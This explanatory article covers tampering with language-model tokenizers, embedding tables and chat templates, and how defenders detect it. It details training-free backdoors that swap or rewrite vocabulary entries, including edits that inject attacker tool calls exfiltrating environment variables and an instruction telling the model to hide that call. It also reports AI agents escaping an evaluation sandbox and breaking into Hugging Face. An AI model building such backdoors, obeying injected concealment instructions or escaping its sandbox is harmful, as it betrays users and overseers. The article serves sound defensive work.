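# Detecting tampered tokenizers and embedding tables in distributed language models

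## The small files that ship with a model, and who can change them

A language model computes with numbers, so every model released for download comes with a tokenizer, the program and data that convert text into numbers and back. It also comes with an embedding table, a matrix that supplies the model with one vector for each number the tokenizer can produce. Tampering means altering either one after the publisher has released the model, so that anyone who downloads the altered copy runs something other than what the publisher made. Such an edit needs no training run and can leave the main weights byte-for-byte unchanged. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tokenizers among the things a "supply-chain adversary" can tamper with, along with model artifacts, software packages and plug-ins.

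### One sentence, ten tokens

A model receives text as token IDs rather than letters. Each ID is a whole number that stands for one token, which can be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) gives an example from the model SmolLM3-3B, whose tokenizer converts "Hello world" into two IDs, 9906 and 1917. The second stands for "world" and the space before it. Hugging Face runs the Hub, the largest site for sharing models, and maintains Transformers, a widely used library for loading them.

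Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of entries or more, which makes them awkward to reason about. Here is an invented one with ten, and with embedding rows only two numbers wide:

| Token ID | String | Embedding row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start-of-text marker) | 0.1, 0.0 |
| 1 | (end-of-text marker) | 0.0, 0.1 |
| 2 | n | 0.2, 0.1 |
| 3 | o | 0.1, 0.2 |
| 4 | t | 0.2, 0.2 |
| 5 | w | 0.1, 0.3 |
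| 6 | ▁ (a space) | 0.0, 0.2 |
| 7 | no | −0.8, 0.3 |
| 8 | not | −0.9, 0.4 |
| 9 | now | 0.7, 0.6 |

The toy tokenizer also has three merge rules, in this order: n + o gives "no", no + t gives "not", and no + w gives "now". Suppose a user types "Not now".

A normaliser acts first and standardises the raw string. The toy one only lower-cases it, which yields "not now". Other normalisers can replace one string with another. Hugging Face's *Components*, the reference page for the company's tokenizer library, gives an example of a Replace rule that turns "banana" into "benene". Google's Gemma 3 uses a Replace rule in its normaliser, so having one is not suspicious in itself, although its contents may be.

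Next, a pre-tokenizer cuts the string into chunks, and no token may span two of them. The toy pre-tokenizer cuts at the space and replaces it with a visible mark, leaving "not" and "▁now". Inside each chunk, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the merge rules. The letters n, o, t become no, t and then not. The second chunk becomes ▁, no, w and then ▁, now. No rule joins the space mark to anything, so it remains a separate token. The tokenizer then looks up the three tokens in the vocabulary and gets their numbers, 8, 6 and 9. Finally, a post-processor adds any special tokens the model expects, in this case the start-of-text marker, and the model receives 0, 8, 6, 9.

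This method is byte-pair encoding. Some models instead use Unigram, which has no merge rules. It evaluates several ways of splitting a text and keeps the most probable. In those models, the numbers to compare are the scores used to choose between splits.

The model receives only the token IDs. It uses each ID as a row number in the embedding table, so ID 8 becomes the vector (−0.9, 0.4). The model's layers transform these vectors and end with one last vector, h. The output head has a row wᵢ for every token ID i and computes a score for each, sᵢ = wᵢ · h. Some models reuse the embedding table as the output head. If the toy model does so and h is (1.0, 0.5), token 9 scores 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.0, token 8 scores −0.7, and no other token scores above 0.3. Software that always takes the highest score picks ID 9. The decoder looks up 9 in the vocabulary and prints "now", and the cycle repeats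 until the software picks the end-of-text marker.

A text file maps the number 9 to the word "now". The weights don't contain the word, but training attached a pattern of use to row 9 of the embedding table. The model depends on the file and the table matching but cannot check that they do, so an attacker who swaps or rewrites vocabulary entries can change what a user reads without changing any calculation inside the model.

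### Which file holds what

In the layout that the Transformers library uses, a model is a folder. File lists vary a little from one model to the next, but a typical folder contains these:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| tokenizer.json | vocabulary, merge rules, added tokens, and the settings of the normaliser, pre-tokenizer, post-processor and decoder |
| tokenizer_config.json | the kind of tokenizer, the special tokens that mark start, end and padding, and often the chat template |
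| special_tokens_map.json, added_tokens.json | special and added tokens, in folders that older software wrote |
| config.json | the model's type and dimensions, including the size of its vocabulary |
| chat_template.jinja | the chat template, where the publisher keeps it as a separate file |
| files ending in .safetensors | the weights |

The chat template, the least familiar of these files, is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. In Hugging Face's example, a user asks one question about gravity. The template's output begins with a system turn the user never wrote, followed by the question between markers and an opening for the assistant's reply. Templates can therefore legitimately put words before a user's message, and an attacker who poisons a template can abuse that position.

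According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes*, the library no longer writes the two older files, special_tokens_map.json and added_tokens.json, and now saves their contents in the other two tokenizer files, but it still reads the old ones when it loads an older tokenizer. A reviewer who skips them may therefore miss something that takes effect. If someone loads an older tokenizer and saves it again with version 5, the new folder will lack these files, so their absence can have an innocent explanation.

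The embedding table is usually stored in the weight files, as one named array among many, rather than in a small file of its own. The output head is stored the same way if the model has a separate one. A person can open tokenizer.json in a text editor and read the string beside ID 8, but reading row 8 of the embedding table takes a program that understands the weight format.

Embedding vectors are sometimes distributed without the rest of the model. A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors that the loading software places before the user's tokens. These vectors have no token IDs or strings, so vocabulary checks cannot detect them. Fine-tuners who add tokens to a vocabulary must also supply embedding rows for them, and some distribute only those rows in a small file that users attach to a base model. Users of image generators similarly share files of one or a few vectors that give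 the text encoder a new word. These small files deserve the same suspicion as a full set of weights, because the model processes their vectors like any others.

People who run models on their own computers mostly use another format, GGUF. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, lists single-file deployment as a design goal, meaning that one file should contain everything needed to run the model. The file starts with a header and a block of labelled metadata, followed by the weights. The label tokenizer.ggml.tokens holds a list of strings in which each string's position is its token ID. The toy vocabulary would be a list of ten strings, and exchanging the last two would swap IDs 8 and 9. Other labels hold the merge rules, the added tokens, a type code for each token and the chat template. The weights include the embedding table and output head, named token_embd and output.

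The GGUF specification also allows an entry that contains a complete tokenizer.json, for programs that can use Hugging Face's tokenizers directly. One file can therefore carry two vocabularies, and the program that loads it determines which one takes effect. A defender has to check both, or find out which one the deployed program reads.

### The route from publisher to user

| Stage | Who can write to the files |
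|---|---|
| Publisher's repository | staff with write access, automated build systems with publishing rights, anyone who steals their credentials |
| Third-party quantiser or fine-tuner | that person, on a private machine, before uploading |
| Model hub | the uploader, who can replace a file under the same name at any time; the hub's operator |
| Local cache | any program that runs under the user's account, administrators, anyone with write access to a shared disk |
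| Container image | whoever builds the image, maintains the image beneath it, or can push to the registry |
| Loading code | the library's maintainers, the deployer, and the uploader if the user allows code from the repository to run |

At the first stage, more parties can change the files than the publisher's name implies. The security documentation around Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* has entries for user access tokens, Git over SSH, single sign-on and "trusted publishers" for automated builds. Each is a way into an account and therefore needs guarding.

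Most of the exposure is in the second stage, at least for GGUF. Publishers typically release weights at full precision, and volunteers then quantise them, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on ordinary hardware. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hub repositories as of April 2026, and put GGUF at roughly 89.5% of quantised model distributions there. These files usually carry no signatures or build records, so users rely on download counts as a sign of safety. Editing one takes little skill. Mintlify's *GGUF format*, a documentation page for the llama.cpp inference software, links to one tool that converts and quantises models on the Hub and to another that edits GGUF metadata in a browser. Both have ordinary uses, but someone could also use them to tamper with a vocabulary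 entry.

GGUF has metadata fields for the source repository, the parent model and the name of the quantiser. These fields help a defender find something to compare the file with, but they don't prove where it came from, because whoever writes the file fills them in.

Divyanshu (2026) points out in *Tokenizer Tampering* that fine-tuning does not regenerate the vocabulary, so a tampered tokenizer carries over into every derived model. A fine-tuner can therefore distribute a tampered file without knowing it.

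The files can still be changed after download, but these later stages get less attention because the files seem to have reached their destination. A cached copy is an ordinary file that anyone with write access to it can edit. A container image includes whatever copy the builder had at the time, without the original repository's history. An approval at download doesn't cover changes made to either copy afterwards.

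The same tokenizer files can behave differently depending on the software that loads them. When a program asks Transformers for a tokenizer, the library reads tokenizer_config.json, determines the model type, looks up the matching class and picks an engine to run it. According to the Hugging Face release notes, the choice of engine depends on which files and software packages are available. Before version 5, the library kept two implementations of many tokenizers, a slow one in Python and a fast one in Rust, and Hugging Face acknowledges that discrepancies between them led to subtle bugs. Two machines that nobody has tampered with can therefore split the same sentence differently, so a defender comparing tokenizers needs to use the same library version for both before treating a difference as evidence of tampering.

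### What there is to compare with

What a defender can ask of these files depends on what else is at hand.

When the publisher's repository is reachable and the received files are supposed to be the same model, the repository can serve as a trusted copy. Comparing the text in the two copies then shows definitively whether any string, ID, merge rule, setting or line of the template differs. In a quantised GGUF, the vocabulary and template should still match the original entry by entry, but quantisation rounds the weights, often including the embedding table, so comparing embedding rows requires a tolerance.

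If a fine-tuned model has no reference copy, the defender may only be able to compare it with a related model, such as its base model or another fine-tune of that base. Some differences will be legitimate, so the defender has to check whether the fine-tuner's declared changes account for all of them. New special tokens for calling tools would be easy to explain, but a new string for an old ID would not, because fine-tuning doesn't change existing vocabulary entries. The comparison can't reveal tampering that happened in a common ancestor, because both models contain it.

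Sometimes the defender has nothing to compare the files with, but can still check whether they are internally consistent and resemble those of a normal tokenizer. One check is whether text survives encoding and decoding. Another is whether the vocabulary contains strings that no ordinary body of text would have produced. These checks can raise suspicion but seldom establish whether someone has tampered with the files. The untampered toy tokenizer returns "Not now" as "not now" because its normaliser converts capitals to lowercase, while a toy tokenizer with "not" and "now" swapped returns "not now" unchanged because it encodes and decodes with the same wrong table.

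### Why a clean scan proves little here

Hugging Face documents that the Hub runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file in a repository at each commit, including tokenizer.json. Commercial scanners add to this. Guardian, from the company Protect AI, catches exploits in pickle and Keras files, two formats that can run code when a program opens them, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, from the security company JFrog, lists nine types of model file that JFrog's Xray product can search for malicious code. The list includes GGUF but not JSON.

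An edited vocabulary contains no malicious code for a scanner to find. If someone swaps "not" and "now" in the toy tokenizer, the file is still valid JSON full of ordinary words, and its length does not change. Recognising the edit requires information about which word the model learned to associate with row 8, which is in the weights or the publisher's copy. Hashing the weights does not help either, because the edit leaves the safetensors file unchanged, so its hash (a short fingerprint computed from its bytes) stays the same. In GGUF, the hash of the whole file does change, but it also changes whenever someone quantises the model with different settings, and a hash is useful only if there is a trusted one to compare it with.

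The direct evidence for this gap concerns chat templates. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several GGUF models with malicious templates to Hugging Face, and they show that a scan of one of them, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, finished with no warning. They explain that each scanner handles the threat its makers had in mind, and that all of them treat a template as configuration. Divyanshu, writing for the security company HiddenLayer, argues that the same gap exists for tokenizer.json because security checks concentrate on malicious code, leaked secrets, and changes to the weights or the computational graph. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, and the article reports no scan of a tampered tokenizer. The claim about tokenizer files is therefore an inference from what scanners look for, though it is plausible and consistent with JFrog's list.

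## What an edited tokenizer does to a model

A tokenizer encodes text into token IDs and decodes IDs back into text, and an edit can corrupt either step. *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, a post by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, distinguishes encoding attacks from decoding attacks. In an encoding attack, the user's text is turned into the wrong IDs, so the model responds to something the user did not write. In a decoding attack, the model receives the right input and picks the right IDs, but the tokenizer turns them into the wrong text. Merge rules and the normaliser affect only encoding. The vocabulary is used for both steps, so a single change to it often causes both kinds of error.

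### Two edits, traced by hand

The toy vocabulary from the previous section has no pair of opposites, so we add the word "yes" at ID 10, with the embedding row (0.8, −0.3), and assume that further entries supply its letters and merge rules. The word "no" keeps ID 7 and its row (−0.8, 0.3). An attacker then opens tokenizer.json and swaps the two IDs, so that "no" has ID 10 and "yes" has ID 7.

Suppose a user answers "No" to the question "Delete the file?" The edited tokenizer's normaliser lower-cases the word, the first merge rule joins n and o, and the tokenizer looks up "no" and finds ID 10. With the start-of-text marker in front, the model receives 0, 10, where the genuine tokenizer would have produced 0, 7. Row 10 of the embedding table holds the vector learned for "yes", so the model receives "yes" as the user's answer.

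Output goes wrong in the same way. Suppose the model's last internal vector h is (1.0, −0.5). Token 10 scores 0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.95, "now" scores 0.4, and token 7 scores −0.95. The software picks ID 10, which the model learned as "yes", but the edited tokenizer decodes it as "no".

The two errors can cancel. If the user asks the model to repeat the word "no", the model reads "yes", repeats it, and the decoder prints "no". A round-trip test misses a swap for the same reason. The phrase "Not now" still becomes 0, 8, 6, 9 because it uses neither of the swapped IDs. Most text doesn't use them either, so a model with a swapped pair seems to work normally in casual use.

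An attacker can also change a string without changing any numbers. Suppose the attacker starts from the genuine file and changes the string at ID 9 from "now" to "not now". In the earlier worked example, where h was (1.0, 0.5), ID 9 still wins with a score of 1.0, but the reader sees "not now". The decoder looks up one ID at a time and prints whatever string it finds, so the new string can be any length and can contain a web address or a line of code. The edit makes the file inconsistent, because the merge rule no + w still yields "now", which is no longer in the vocabulary. A defender can notice this mismatch without a reference copy, although a careful attacker would also delete the rule.

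NVIDIA's example is a third variant and uses a real vocabulary. The tokenizer of BERT, an older language model from Google, turns "deny all unauthorized users" into six IDs, including 9772 for "deny". The Red Team changed the ID for "deny" to 3499, the ID for "allow", so the model receives the same input as it would for "allow all unauthorized users". Unlike a swap, this edit gives two strings the same ID and leaves 9772 without a string. NVIDIA describes the decoding of 3499 as undefined because it could produce either word.

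A vocabulary should pair each string with exactly one ID, but according to NVIDIA the usual loading code in Transformers does not enforce this. Counting duplicate and missing IDs would expose the "deny" edit in seconds, but it would not detect a clean swap of IDs.

### The first training-free backdoor

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, turned such edits into a systematic method called TFLexAttack, which they presented as the first backdoor attack on language models that requires no training. They assume an attacker who has a public model but neither its training data nor the money to retrain it. The attacker edits the tokenizer, leaves the weights unchanged, and republishes the model, perhaps claiming record performance to attract users.

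In the substitution version, the attacker swaps trigger words with other tokens in the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues choose these tokens by distance in the embedding table, because a random choice could pair "good" with a word of similar meaning and have little effect. They average the embedding rows of the triggers, for instance "good" and "great", and find an antonym for that average. They then collect the antonym's nearest neighbours until there is one candidate for every trigger.

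The remaining step pairs each trigger with the candidate it will be swapped with. Let Qᵢⱼ be the distance between trigger i and candidate j, and let Sᵢⱼ be 1 if the attack pairs them and 0 otherwise. The attack chooses the pairing that maximises the sum of all Qᵢⱼ × Sᵢⱼ. This is a standard assignment problem, which the Jonker-Volgenant algorithm solves. For example, suppose "good" is 5 from "bad" and 4 from "awful", while "great" is 6 from "bad" and 3 from "awful". Pairing "good" with "bad" and "great" with "awful" gives 5 + 3 = 8. The other pairing gives 4 + 6 = 10, so the attack swaps "good" with "awful" and "great" with "bad". A defender with a trusted copy can easily recognise the result, because a few entries have been swapped in pairs of opposites.

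Substitution removes the trigger from what the model reads. Huang and colleagues also describe insertion, which suits an attacker who wants a translation to keep a politician's name and add an insult to it. BERT's tokenizer has a single token for "obama". The attacker makes the tokenizer split the name into two invented pieces, "oba" and "##ma", where the ## marks a piece that continues a word. One piece takes the ID of a word the attacker has chosen, such as "good", and the other stands in for the original name, so the model reads "good obama". The attacker can insert more words by splitting the pieces again. A string such as "U.S." can't be split this way because it already consists of single characters.

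In the toy vocabulary, inserting a word also changes how the model reads other text. To make "now" read as "not now", an attacker could delete the rule no + w, so that the word stays in the pieces "no" and "w", then give "no" the ID 8, which belonged to "not", and "w" the ID 9, which belonged to "now". But "no" is also a word, so the model would read "not" whenever a user typed "no". The string "not" would also need a new ID.

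Huang and colleagues tested both versions on three tasks. For each task, they used one model for each common kind of tokenizer: byte-pair encoding, Unigram, and WordPiece, which BERT uses and which is similar to byte-pair encoding.

| Task | Models | Success of substitution | Success of insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | 78–87% | 70–97% |
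| Finding names in news text | BERT, GPT-2, ALBERT | 100% | 80–92% |
| Translating English news into German | BERT2BERT, mBART50, T5 | 100% | 100% |

The edits do little harm on ordinary inputs. In sentiment classification, substitution lowered AUC by 0.74 points on average, and insertion lowered it by around 3 points. AUC is the percentage chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. Inserting three words usually led to lower attack success and lower accuracy than inserting two. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the invented pieces, which also appear in unrelated words.

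Every success rate on the film reviews, one of the two sentiment datasets, is a whole multiple of 1/32, which would fit a test on just 32 triggered sentences. In a test that small, one sentence changes the result by about three percentage points. The perfect score for substitution on names follows almost directly from the set-up, because the edit removes the name from the model's input, so the model can't find it.

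The translation results are more informative for a defender. On sentences without the targeted names, the quality score was unchanged to two decimal places. A benchmark that lacks the trigger can't reveal this kind of edit, however large it is. The sentiment triggers, however, were some of the most frequent adjectives in the data, so a tester who tried a few sentences containing "good" would have noticed something wrong.

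All of these models were small and are now old, and no direct replication on current chat models appears to have been published. Later training-free attacks on newer models use the chat template (*BadTemplate*, 2026) or tokenizer transplants (*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, 2026) instead. The mechanism should carry over to current models, since they also use a token ID as a row number. The success rates may not carry over, because many current vocabularies have separate tokens for the same word with a capital letter or with a space in front. An attacker would have to edit all of them or accept that the trigger works only some of the time.

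### One changed string in a model that uses tools

A sentiment classifier returns a label, but many newer models also write tool calls, which are structured text naming a function and its arguments for the surrounding program to run. A decoding edit matters more in these models because the program can act on the altered text before anyone reads it.

In May 2026, Divyanshu demonstrated three edits to Phi-4 for HiddenLayer, each replacing one string in tokenizer.json. The first changed punctuation that occurs in every web address, so that any address in the model's output led through a server the attacker controlled. The server could record the request and pass it on, and the user would still get the expected page. The second edit turned a harmless command for listing files into one that deletes a file. The model's report to the user also named the deletion command, which is a useful clue because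 a rewritten string appears everywhere the model uses that token, in conversation as well as in commands.

The third edit altered the character that closes a list of tool calls, so that each time the model finished such a list, the tokenizer added a call written by the attacker. In HiddenLayer's video, this second call sent the machine's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys, to the attacker's server. The server returned an instruction to the model never to mention the second call, and the user saw only the completed request.

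According to Divyanshu, the technique works on models in safetensors, GGUF and ONNX, a format that stores a model as a graph of operations. Safetensors and ONNX models can load the same tokenizer.json, and the list of strings inside a GGUF file is just as easy to edit.

The demonstration comes from a security vendor and gives no success rates. Once the model picks the edited ID, the attacker's string always follows, but how often the model picks that ID is an open question. A large vocabulary may have several tokens that contain a closing bracket, some of them joined to a quotation mark or a brace, and an edit to one has no effect when the model uses another. The extra text must also pass any checks the receiving program makes. Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, a commentary from the consultancy ControlPlane, adds that structural characters make good targets because they appear predictably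 in tool calls and addresses, and that an attacker can test candidates offline on the public model until one works well. Holmes also cites HiddenLayer's statement that no publicly available scanner covered this class of attack at the time.

### Edits after the download

Huang and colleagues and HiddenLayer both consider an attacker who uploads a tampered model and waits for users to download it. NVIDIA is more concerned with an attacker who already has some access to the user's systems and can edit the tokenizer in the local cache, or leave the cache untouched and point the software at a different folder.

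NVIDIA describes two other ways to alter the tokenizer file. Jupyter, a program for running code in notebooks, executes the scripts in its startup directory whenever a new notebook opens, so an attacker can place a script there that rewrites the file before the notebook loads it. An attacker can also alter the file while a container image is being built. NVIDIA therefore advises verifying the files at runtime as well as in storage.

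Editing the tokenizer lets an attacker discreetly keep influencing a system after breaking in, and the tokenizer file is readable text that can be changed without special tools. The edit gives no new access, because an attacker who can write startup scripts can already run code on the machine. NVIDIA expects attackers to use the technique as a later step in a longer attack.

Logs may not help an investigator afterwards, because many systems record only the input and output text. With the "deny" edit, such a log would show a user asking to deny access and the model allowing it, which looks like an ordinary model error. If the log also includes token IDs, the investigator can see that the tokenizer encoded "deny" as 3499.

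### More tokens for the same text

Some edits preserve the meaning of the input but increase the number of tokens. If an attacker removes the toy tokenizer's first merge rule, n + o, the tokenizer can no longer form "no", or "not" and "now", which build on it. The phrase "not now" then takes seven tokens instead of three. The model still has an embedding row for every letter, so it may well interpret the input correctly, but it has to process more than twice as many tokens.

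In *When Tokenizers Drift*, the security company TrendAI changed only the merge strategy in the tokenizers of small open models. It ran the same short sentences in English, Hindi and Chinese through the original and altered tokenizers, three times each. The altered tokenizers produced about 2.09 times as many tokens per character. English text went from 0.321 to 0.681 tokens per character, so a model that accepts 4,000 tokens at once could fit about 5,900 characters instead of about 12,500. Tokenization slowed by 8 to 40% at the 95th percentile of requests. TrendAI compared languages only on GPT-2, where the increases were larger for Chinese and Hindi than for English.

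TrendAI assumes 1,500 characters per request and a price of $8 per million tokens. At the English rates above, the input cost of a thousand requests would rise from about $3.85 to about $8.17. The edit does not directly lengthen the model's answers, because decoding does not use merge rules, but in a conversation the software encodes earlier answers again as part of the next input.

TrendAI writes that the affected models answer normally, but it reports no accuracy scores, and there is some reason to doubt the claim. *FragToken* (2026) describes a related attack in which a dishonest contractor fine-tunes a model to write its answers in smaller pieces and leaves the tokenizer unchanged. A first attempt, which trained the model to use the smallest pieces available, cut average accuracy from 81.88% to 72.41%. The experiment fragmented output rather than input, but it suggests that extreme fragmentation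 can damage a model visibly enough for users to complain.

FragToken also shows that token counts can rise without an edited tokenizer. If a user pays someone else to run the model, the provider may be over-reporting usage. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a provider could over-report usage by 50.85% without triggering an audit, even when the customer could see all of the model's reasoning. An engineer may also have copied the wrong tokenizer from another project.

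TrendAI recommends keeping a small set of sentences in several languages, recording how many tokens each needs, and raising an alarm when the number of tokens per character changes by more than 10 to 15%. Running the received tokenizer on these sentences detects fragmented input whether or not the bill has risen. It does not detect a swap of "yes" and "no", because the token count stays the same.

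### Normalisers and special tokens

TrendAI also edited the normaliser rules in tokenizer.json for a copy of TinyLlama, a small open chat model, and connected the model to a customer-support program that could run commands. After the edit, a plain "yes" led the program to download EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus makers use for testing. The demonstration depended on the program executing any reply that looked like a command. A program that asked for confirmation or accepted only a fixed list of actions should have stopped the download.

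A normaliser edit is in some ways easier to find than a vocabulary edit, because it adds or changes a rule in a part of the file short enough for a person to read in full. Its effect can still be broad, since one replacement rule acts on every input that contains the matching string.

Special tokens are another target, since they mark which text comes from the system's operator and which from the user. TrendAI warns that swapping their IDs could cause a model to ignore safety instructions, but did not test this. Even without tampering, tokenizers commonly convert the written form of a special token into its reserved ID when it appears in ordinary text. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026), a paper proposing a defence, tested 16,415 altered spellings of special tokens, with changed capitals, added spaces or unusual forms of the letters. Without a defence, 27.3% of them still put a reserved ID into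 the model's input. A forged token that gets through is therefore weak evidence of an edit, much weaker than a special token whose ID differs from the one in the publisher's copy.

### What each edit leaves behind

The files below are those in a Transformers folder. An attacker who combines several edits may remove some of these traces. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) supports unreachable tokens as a trace of edited merge rules. It warns that carelessly reordering the rules produces unfamiliar encodings and leaves some tokens that no text can produce.

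| Edit | File changed | Effect | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging the IDs of two words | tokenizer.json, vocabulary | The model reads each word as the other, and the decoder prints each as the other | Two entries differ from the trusted copy; no duplicates, no gaps, and the token count stays the same |
| Giving two words the same ID | tokenizer.json, vocabulary | The model reads one word as the other; decoding becomes ambiguous | One ID with two strings, another with none |
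| Rewriting the string of one ID | tokenizer.json, vocabulary | New text appears wherever the model picks that ID | An unusual string, often a long one; possibly a merge rule whose result has no entry |
| Splitting a word to insert another | tokenizer.json, vocabulary and sometimes merge rules | The model reads an extra word beside the trigger | More tokens for the trigger; several changed entries; errors in other words that share the pieces |
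| Removing or reordering merge rules | tokenizer.json, merge rules | The same text needs more tokens, so costs rise and less text fits | More tokens per character; vocabulary entries that no text can produce |
| Changing a normaliser rule | tokenizer.json, normaliser | The tokenizer alters the user's text before splitting it | A new or changed rule; decoded text that differs from the typed text |
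| Changing the ID of a special token | tokenizer.json, tokenizer_config.json or the two older special-token files | The model may confuse the operator's words with the user's | A marker whose ID differs from the trusted copy, or files in one folder that disagree about it |

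## Establishing that the files are the publisher's own

A defender needs a trusted copy to detect a clean swap of two token IDs. Getting one takes six steps: find the real publisher, pin one revision of the repository, obtain hashes by a second route, verify a signature over every file, store the result as a golden reference, and verify again whenever a program loads the model. A golden reference is a copy of the genuine files that the defender compares with every later copy. Many publishers sign nothing, so the defender often has to skip the signature check and rely more on the hashes.

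### Finding the real publisher

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its address on the Hub is openai/privacy-filter, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May, HiddenLayer reported a counterfeit at Open-OSS/privacy-filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). The counterfeiter had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The only change was an added instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

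The counterfeit reached first place on the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-made patterns.

Comparing the downloaded files with the hashes on the repository's page would not have exposed the counterfeit, because the counterfeiter supplied both. The counterfeiter also named the malicious function `_verify_checksum_integrity`, so it would have looked like a safety check to anyone skimming the script. This was ordinary malware, and HiddenLayer does not report an edited tokenizer. But the same disguise would work for a repository in which only the tokenizer had been edited, and that repository would need no suspicious script.

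A defender should therefore start at the publisher's own website or paper, follow its link to the Hub, and copy the account name exactly. A plausible organisation name doesn't prove that the account belongs to the publisher, because an outsider may register a company's name on a hub before the company does.

This is harder for community conversions, because no page on the original publisher's site links to an unofficial GGUF. The defender can identify the volunteer who uploaded it, but then has to decide whether to trust that volunteer. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical loader under another account, and five of them had GGUF in their names.

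### Pinning one revision

A repository on the Hub is a Git repository, so every saved change is a commit with its own ID. If a user requests a model by name alone, the software downloads whatever the default branch contains at that moment. Pinning means requesting one commit by its full ID. Branch names and tags are poor substitutes because the uploader can move them to other commits.

Git calculates a commit's ID from the contents of the files and the history before them, so changing a file produces a different ID. But Git traditionally uses SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. Also, a program that fetches single files over the web can't recompute the commit ID without the rest of the Git data, so it depends on the host to send the files that belong to that commit.

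The author name on an unsigned commit is weak evidence of who made it. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) and warns that an attacker could commit to the others under a maintainer's alias. It also notes that any organisation member with write permission can modify every model the organisation owns.

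Even where a signature existed, outsiders had trouble checking it. When *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined signatures on Hugging Face, the site did not publish its users' public keys, so the study had to rely on the site's own "verified" label.

### Getting the hashes by a second route

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, while changing a single character of tokenizer.json changes about half of the hash's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one; trying candidates at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If two files have the same hash, a defender can treat them as identical.

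A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that it was the right file to begin with. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, makes this point about lockfiles, in which software projects record the hashes of the packages they use. The value of a hash therefore depends on where it came from. A hash from the same server as the file adds little, because anyone who can replace the file there may be able to replace the hash too.

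In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber-security evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they entered its production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. They got in through a malicious dataset that exploited a loader that ran remote code and a template injection in a configuration file.

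Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". It makes a stronger claim about the company's container images and published packages, calling them "verified clean". "No evidence" means that a search found nothing, and the disclosure does not explain how the company searched. Checking every public model against an independent record would be an enormous job, since the Hub hosts more than two million.

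Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July. As Dubach summarises it, the agents reached a small set of source-code repositories and obtained write permissions, but the company found no unauthorised commit, workflow change, container image or package that had shipped. Dubach calls these "bounded findings" because someone may have had the power to make a bad release even though none is known.

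There is little reason to suspect that the agents altered a model. OpenAI believes they were looking for solutions to a benchmark, and no altered model appears to have been found. A defender who had recorded a model's hashes before the campaign began on 9 July could compare them with the current files to check whether that model had been altered, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

A second route can be the publisher's website, a signed release announcement, a copy on another hub, or a copy a colleague downloaded months earlier. The routes have to be independent. A nightly mirror of the Hub will also copy a tampered file, and if one automated build updates both the website and the Hub, a compromise of that build can affect both.

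Often no second route exists. The defender can then record the hashes on the day of download and compare them with those a colleague obtains later. This can reveal a change made after the first download, but not an edit that was already there.

### Verifying a signature over every file

Fetching hashes separately for every release is tedious, and a signature lets the publisher send them with the model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced for this purpose in June 2025.

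The signing program hashes the files in a model's folder and writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash. It then signs the whole manifest and saves the result as a separate file, usually called model.sig, so the model files don't change. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the documentation of an early version of the software, describes that file as a bundle containing the verification material and an envelope, which contains the manifest and its signature. The manifest is a statement in the in-toto format, a general format for signed claims about software.

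Suppose the publisher of the toy model signs a folder of four files, and someone later swaps the IDs of "not" and "now". The hashes here are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the received file |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 5e1a… | 5e1a… |
| tokenizer.json | c07d… | 92f4… |
| chat_template.jinja | 1b88… | 1b88… |
| model.safetensors | e3d6… | e3d6… |

If an attacker changes only tokenizer.json, the verifier rejects the folder because that file no longer matches the manifest, even though the weights do. If the attacker also edits the manifest, the publisher's signature is no longer valid. If the attacker signs the new manifest with another identity, verification fails as long as the defender requires the publisher's identity. The attacker's best option is to delete model.sig, which makes the model look like the great majority of models on the Hub, which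 are unsigned. A defender can stop this only by knowing that the publisher signs its releases and rejecting unsigned copies.

#### Are the tokenizer and template covered?

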